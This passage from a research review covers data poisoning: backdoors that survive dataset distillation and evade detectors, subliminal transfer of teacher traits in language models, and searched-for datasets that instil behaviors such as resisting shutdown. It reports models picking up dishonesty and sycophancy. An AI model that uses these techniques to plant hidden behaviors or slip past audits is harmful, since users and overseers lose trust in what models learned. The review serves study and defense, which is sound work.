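Before these attacks, some researchers thought that distillation protected against poisoned data. Chung and colleagues cite studies in which distillation counteracted backdoors in the original examples. *Dark Distillation* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) describes a prevailing belief that distilled sets are inherently secure.

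The belief is partly right when the distiller is honest, the poison is rare, and the attacker hasn't adapted it to distillation. Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues' fixed patch failed in most cases. But it reached a success rate of 80% on SVHN with AlexNet, so even an honest distiller can't count on distillation to remove a simple backdoor. Larger amounts of poison get through more easily. In one case on STL-10, the success rate rose from about 12% to 99% as the poisoned share of the original data grew from 1% to 50%.

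In *RDM-DC* (2023), Zheng and Li found a similar pattern with distribution matching. Poison meant to lower a model's overall accuracy had no effect when it made up 1% of the data. Distribution matching copies the average features of the real images, and 1% of the images can shift that average by only about 1%.

But a small shift can still change the label a model gives one chosen image. Zheng and Li designed poisoned images whose features resembled those of a target image, and gave them the label they wanted for the target. Models trained on the distilled set could then misclassify the target as intended. This attack has no trigger, but it is another case where poison adapted to the distillation method survived.

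None of this protects a buyer from a dishonest distiller, who can keep adjusting the trigger until it survives.

### Altering a finished distilled set

The earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had the original data or could add to it. Yang and Zhang showed that an attacker who has only the finished distilled set can add a backdoor to it. A model trained on that set has learned what the classes look like, so the attacker can use it to produce substitutes for the original photographs. The attacker then uses these substitutes to alter the distilled images while trying to preserve their effect on ordinary training. For a small CIFAR-10 set, this took less than a minute on one consumer GPU.

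The table shows results for a ConvNet student trained for 100 epochs.

| Distilled set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching, 1 image per class | 27.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching, 10 per class | 42.6% | 35.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trajectory matching, 10 per class | 51.7% | 37.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, distribution matching, 50 per class | 54.2% | 35.3% | 99.3% |
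| MNIST, gradient matching, 50 per class | 97.7% | 89.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching with random image changes, 10 per class | 23.3% | 8.4% | 41.9% |

The backdoor worked almost every time in most of these tests, but it often lowered accuracy a lot. Yang and Zhang call the loss acceptable. A buyer who was promised 54% accuracy and got 35% would probably disagree, and might suspect the data. A buyer who didn't know what accuracy to expect would have less reason to suspect it.

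The success rate also varied with the networks used. When gradient matching distilled CIFAR-10 to ten images per class, the rate was 100% for VGG students and 88% for a ResNet-18, but only 41% for AlexNet, with large differences between runs. These tests all used a ConvNet to alter the images. When Yang and Zhang used AlexNet instead, the rate fell to about 20%. These results don't support their description of the attack as highly effective across architectures.

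Yang and Zhang printed unaltered and altered images side by side and argue that users would struggle to notice the changes without the unaltered version for comparison. Distilled images already look strange, so small changes don't stand out. They didn't test this on people. The work appeared in March as *Poisoned Distillation* in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference on AI (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

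### How existing defenses did

Liu and colleagues tested nine existing defenses against their stronger attack. Three examine or repair the trained model, three check or clean each input when the model is in use, and three screen the training data.

The defenses that work on the model all failed. Two of them, ABS and Neural Cleanse, check the model's behavior for signs of a backdoor, and neither flagged any of the backdoored models. A third, neural attention distillation, retrains the model with a clean teacher and some clean data to remove the backdoor, but it left every model assigning all images to a single class.

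Cleaning the inputs worked better against the backdoor but damaged the pictures. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and the original algorithm, a network trained to remove noise reduced the attack success rate from 99.9% to zero, but clean accuracy dropped from 63.5% to 26.4%. Another method reduced accuracy even more in most cases, and it requires the defender to know the trigger in advance.

The most successful defense was STRIP, which overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the model's prediction changes. It usually changes for an ordinary picture but stays the same when the input contains a strong trigger. In 14 of 16 cases, STRIP missed at most 11% of the triggered images and wrongly rejected at most 2.3% of the clean ones. In the other two, both on FashionMNIST with gradient matching, it missed all the triggered images. Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who accepts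 a lower success rate can make STRIP less effective. STRIP doesn't identify a poisoned distilled set before training, so the victim would still have a backdoored model.

Screening the distilled images was unreliable. One of the three methods, SCAn, didn't flag the attacker's class in any test. Another, SPECTRE, separated backdoored from clean images perfectly on SVHN with the original algorithm, but on STL-10 it was right no more than half the time, no better than guessing. Such methods look for examples that stand out from a clean majority. In a distilled set with ten images per class, the attacker's class may not have a clean majority, because the optimizer can spread the backdoor over all ten images.

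Chung and colleagues tested eight defenses, including some of the same ones, and concluded that none was effective against their optimized trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 100 distilled images, four didn't lower the trigger's success rate at all, and neural attention distillation cut it only to about half.

A version of STRIP that removes suspicious training examples reduced the success rate of the simpler trigger covering the whole picture from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 29.0% to 25.7%. The paper dismisses this defense because of the lost accuracy. That seems too harsh, since many users would accept a loss of about three points to get rid of a backdoor.

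Researchers have found similar problems with other kinds of data. Liu and Du describe an attack on condensed graphs, which are small synthetic networks of linked records. The attack had a high success rate and withstood several defenses.

### Defenses designed for distillation

Zheng and Li designed a defense for an honest distiller whose source data may contain poison. Before matching average features, their method finds the direction in which the features of a batch vary most and uses it to correct the average. They prove that when a poisoned share ε of the data would otherwise shift the average a lot, the correction reduces the shift from roughly ε to roughly ε² times the usual size of the features. With 1% poison, the shift becomes about 100 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

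They report that the defense reduced the success rate of their targeted attacks to 0% with a mild loss of accuracy. The tests covered only distribution matching and attacks on chosen images, so they don't show whether the method stops a backdoor with a trigger. Checking the source data by eye is a poor substitute. Zheng and Li calculate that if 1% of a dataset's images are poisoned, someone who looks at 50 random images has about a 60% chance of seeing no poisoned ones.

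More recent work on robust distillation has dealt with accidental errors. *Robust Dataset Condensation using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim and Song, 2025) presents a method for producing a clean synthetic set from data with noise, such as wrong labels. A backdoor is harder to remove than random noise because the model learns the same false rule from all the poisoned examples.

These methods also have to run during distillation, so they can't help someone who receives a finished set from a dishonest supplier. Yang and Zhang tested no defenses and left them to future work. Two more attacks appeared in March 2026. *SNEAKDOOR* (2026) attacks distribution matching and aims for stealth along with a high success rate and good clean accuracy. *InkDrop* (2026) proposes backdoors meant to be invisible. Research on attacks seems well ahead of research on defenses that buyers can use.

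Ma and Mitra (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, found that a student trained on a clean teacher's outputs for poisoned images could still acquire a strong backdoor. Many distilled sets come with a teacher's soft labels, so a buyer who has checked the teacher would still need to know where the images came from.

Ma and Mitra conclude that the origin and integrity of the data are part of a system's security. A digital signature from the original distiller would reveal the kind of tampering Yang and Zhang describe, because any change to the file would invalidate it, but it would not reveal a backdoor added by the distiller. A buyer who has the original data can distill it again or train on it directly, but most people buy a distilled set because they can't do either.

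## What reading the training data can and cannot reveal

A training algorithm uses data only to compute gradients. Two networks that start from the same weights and get the same gradients therefore stay identical, even if their datasets look nothing alike to a person. Gradient matching relies on this. Gradients from different datasets are rarely exactly equal, but the ten noisy MNIST images show that a rough substitute for a dataset can look nothing like it, so a dataset's appearance doesn't determine what a network learns from it.

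Auditors worry mainly about the reverse case, in which data look fine but train a bad model, as with the backdoored sets in the previous section. The same reasoning applies, because a gradient depends on the exact value of every pixel, including differences too small for a person to notice.

### Objections to the precedent

The noisy MNIST images are not evidence that inspection misses anything, because nobody would accept a folder of static as ordinary training data. This reasoning doesn't apply to distilled sets that look like photographs.

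To make a distilled set, someone also has to deliberately adjust the pixels for hours, usually with access to the full data. Nobody does this to pictures collected in the usual way, so on this view the precedent is a warning about untrusted suppliers and has little to do with everyday data.

Finally, distilled sets lose much of their effect on networks they weren't made for, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network has a harder task. This is less reassuring than it used to be, because many people now fine-tune published models, whose starting weights anyone can download.

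Experiments on data that look more ordinary put these objections to the test.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained accurate classifiers on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels. They took a photograph x, picked a target class t, and searched for a nearly identical picture that an ordinary trained classifier would assign to t:

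> x_adv = the x′ within a small distance ε of x that minimizes L(x′, t)

The researchers labeled each new picture with the target class t, so a person might see a dog labeled "cat". In one version they chose the target class at random, and in the other a fixed rule replaced each class with another. The table shows how accurately new networks trained on these sets classified ordinary test photographs.

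| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If the rule labels every dog picture "cat", a network that learned from these pictures what dogs look like would call real dogs cats. The correct answers must therefore come from the tiny changes to the pictures.

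Ilyas and colleagues explain this with what they call non-robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the picture can destroy that correlation. Ordinary photographs contain many features that are both, and the optimization only separated them from the visible content. This weakens the objection about deliberate work, since networks trained on untouched photographs also learn from patterns that people can't see.

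The images depended less on one network than most distilled sets do. Five architectures learned from images made with a ResNet-50, though some learned more than others. In a related experiment, networks with a different design from the original also learned well, so the images did not simply encode the original network's weights.

An inspector would still have rejected the set because of its labels, even though it trains a fairly good classifier. That false alarm would have been a different mistake from approving data that train a bad classifier. Not every tiny change contains something a network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built misleading pictures that did not train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates such "adversarial bugs" from pictures that use non-robust features.

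### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a hidden signal in training data that nobody had designed. The researchers gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it write data on an unrelated subject, such as continuations of number sequences. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's favorite more often than a control student trained on numbers from an unaltered model did. The effect also appeared with code and written-out reasoning, and some teachers passed on misaligned behavior.

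Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the main result in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They generated 30,000 answers from each teacher and kept 10,000. They also tested preferences for politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

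The teacher's trait seems undetectable in the numbers themselves. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other language models look for the trait in the data, and the models failed to find it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. It ranked a panda sequence above a control sequence only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

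Altered photographs are hard to inspect partly because a person can't see a slightly changed pixel. A reader can see every digit in a list of numbers, and so has all the information, but still can't interpret it.

A smaller experiment from the same work is closer to distilled images. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) uses a version of it in which a digit classifier has three extra outputs that don't stand for any class. The teacher learns MNIST using only its ten class outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. The student is trained without any digits or class labels, yet it classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, ranging from 26% to 76%.

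This noise is truly random, unlike the noise in a distilled set. All the information about digits comes from the three output values, much as a teacher's soft labels can make random photographs useful. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes that noise works better here than structured images because it activates more of the network's internal features.

### The one-step theorem

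Cloud and colleagues proved that a shared starting point favors this kind of transfer. Suppose teacher and student both start from θ₀, and training moves the teacher by Δ. The student then takes one small gradient step to make its outputs more like the teacher's, on any inputs at all. For a squared loss, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write this step as

> student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

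where J contains the derivative of each output on those inputs with respect to each weight. The part of the step that points along Δ is proportional to Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are.

For example, a teacher and a student might both output a·x₁ + b·x₂ and start with weights (a, b) = (0, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the input (1, 2) with label 10 moves the teacher's weights to (1, 2). The student is trained only to match the teacher's output on (1, 1), which is 3. One step moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0.3) and raises its output on the teacher's training input, which it was not trained on, from 0 to 0.9. If the student starts at (5, 0) instead, one step moves its weights to (4.8, −0.2), and its output on that input falls from 5 to 4.4, further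 from the label of 10.

The theorem covers only one small step and does not predict how much of the trait the student acquires. Kitkana and Arora studied a full training run. The student's gradient pointed slightly toward better digit classification on 78% of steps, although the average cosine between the gradient and the direction that improves classification was only 0.0075. When they removed that small component at each step, accuracy fell to chance level (10.1%), but the student learned to copy the extra outputs just as well.

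Transfer also depends on what the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher on digits and clothing and taught it to confuse two kinds of clothing. They then trained students to copy only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A very narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while small convolutional networks picked up almost none.

### Shared starting weights in language models

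Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that transfer requires shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) using Pythia, a family of small language models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They trained students on numbers generated by a biased teacher under many settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

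| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually small without it. Distilled images likewise work best from known starting weights.

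Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. They replaced every number in a set with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A computer could detect such a shift by counting, if it had a clean set for comparison.

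### Failed replications

Subliminal learning is unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named the preferred animal less often than the control did.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut for fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the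 time with an empty one. The original model named them 8.9% of the time.

Other results contradict parts of this account. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got almost 100% preference for the target animal in the same model family. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, which had failed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). These results probably disagree because the effect is sensitive to the training settings.

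Blank and colleagues can partly predict which traits transfer. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. For four animals, adding the vector directly did not change the model's preferences, and those preferences did not pass to students.

A dataset can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on it doesn't acquire that trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait from some datasets that had no effect on students trained in the usual way. When they trained only the student's embedding table, or added meaningless tokens to its system prompt, models that had seemed immune acquired the trait.

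### Ordinary text with unexpected effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that give a model a chosen behavior, such as resisting shutdown, without seeming related to that behavior. Each dataset has about 150 examples, which read like normal instructions and answers. One search method has a language model write descriptions of datasets, generates the data, fine-tunes a small model on the data, and edits the most successful descriptions. Other language models judge whether the data look natural and whether the effect is hard to foresee.

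The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviors. Many also worked on models of other families and sizes, although the search used only a single 1.7-billion-parameter model. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a dataset's effect correctly in 63% of trials, where random guessing would get 50%. A leading language model got 86%.

These scores don't measure how often people misjudge ordinary training data, because the search favored datasets with surprising effects. But such effects also happen by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was found after deployment to have become more dishonest because of a dataset meant to teach it business skills.

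The table compares these cases with distilled images.

| Data | What a person sees | Source of the signal | Where it sits | Effect on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled images | Anything from noise to photographs | Optimized for training | Pixels and soft labels | Usually weaker |
| Altered photographs | Pictures with wrong labels | Features of real photographs, isolated by optimization | Pixels | Varies with architecture |
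| Subliminal numbers | Lists of numbers | By-product of the teacher's trait | Choice of tokens | Usually much weaker |
| Text with side effects | Ordinary questions and answers | Search, sometimes accident | Content and wording | Often carries over |

Distilled images have the largest gap between how they look and how they affect a model, but the text datasets are more worrying for an auditor. They look normal, can arise by accident, and in many cases affect models they weren't made for. Reading also helps most with these datasets, since people did slightly better than chance and a language model did much better.

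### Training a test model

A direct check is to train a model on the data and examine its behavior, as Ye and colleagues did for every candidate dataset. This reliably shows whether a behavior has become more common, but only if the tester knows which behavior to look for and tests in the right setting. Someone who tested the Qwen student that favored wolves with an empty system prompt would have seen little wrong. Backdoors are even harder to find, and the detectors Liu and colleagues ran on models trained on distilled sets missed all of them.

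Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. An auditor has the suspected teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each, and records how the weights change. The tasks require different skills, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method therefore looks for the most consistent direction:

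> trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ · Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Suppose three tasks move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The averages are 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the skill dominates the average change. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7, and dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

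The auditor then exaggerates the change in that direction and reads the model's output. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the altered model mentioned the hidden favorite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and hardly affected task performance. The tests covered only animal preferences, and the method needs several datasets from one teacher. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find.

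### Influence and gradients

Measuring influence revealed some of the content of distilled images, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model learned from a dataset can't tell which test images to use. Hadley and Gultepe point out that with subliminal data, even if someone traced a model's preference for owls back to particular lists of numbers, the lists would not explain it.

Gradients can sometimes predict, before training, how much a student will learn from a dataset. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tests a score called coverage, the cosine between the student's first update and the direction in which training moved the teacher. In the small digit networks, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with how much students learned. Computing coverage requires the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, which someone who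 receives only a dataset doesn't have.

The score was not reliable in language models. Madl found that a preference for a single word can pass to a student through related words in the model's vocabulary, whatever the starting weights. When students trained on a teacher's outputs with a company's name removed from the loss, the probability they gave that name still rose to 0.40 on average. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words can detect this preference, but not sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Students picked up sycophancy at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

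Hadley and Gultepe found that gradients on subliminal numbers correlated with the teacher's trait when they created the trait by adding a vector to the teacher's activations.

### Screening by other models

A language model can read far more data than a person can, and its 86% score on the text datasets suggests that it also reads more perceptively. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an auditor in which GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row dataset and reports harmful patterns, their frequency and any apparent triggers. Such an auditor can report only what the rows show, so it can report very little about lists of random-looking numbers.

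Hu and colleagues get further by using the student's base model as a measuring instrument. If a teacher's system prompt caused the trait, then in theory no other prompt predicts the teacher's answers as well on average. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt:

1. Place 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and optimize them until the model predicts the dataset well.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
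3. Build the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that most improve the model's predictions of the data.

Given numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher, SALVE produced a prompt describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. In the same test, a language model that was given examples from the dataset and proposed prompts over many rounds never named the right animal.

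SALVE also worked on mixtures of subliminal and unrelated data whenever the mixture still changed a student's behavior. It was less reliable for teachers whose trait came from an added vector. These tests used traits that fit in a short prompt. An auditor also has to know which model to use.

Rewriting suspicious data is an unreliable alternative. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that student models still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many cases.

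### Records of where data came from

An auditor could use records of origin to learn things that the data can't reveal, such as which model wrote a list of numbers, what its system prompt was, and whether it shares a base model with the student. The records could also show that someone had optimized a set of pictures. Madl recommends controlling the training process and tracking origins for behaviors that escape checks on the finished model, but did not test how much this would catch.

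An auditor can also miss a problem when the records are accurate. In one test of SALVE, the data were real examples of people's preferences between answers, chosen because a model with a hidden instruction would favor them. A record of each example's source would be correct and unremarkable, because the signal comes from which examples someone kept. SALVE detected the instruction, but to find it in the records, an auditor would need to know how the examples were selected and which were left out.
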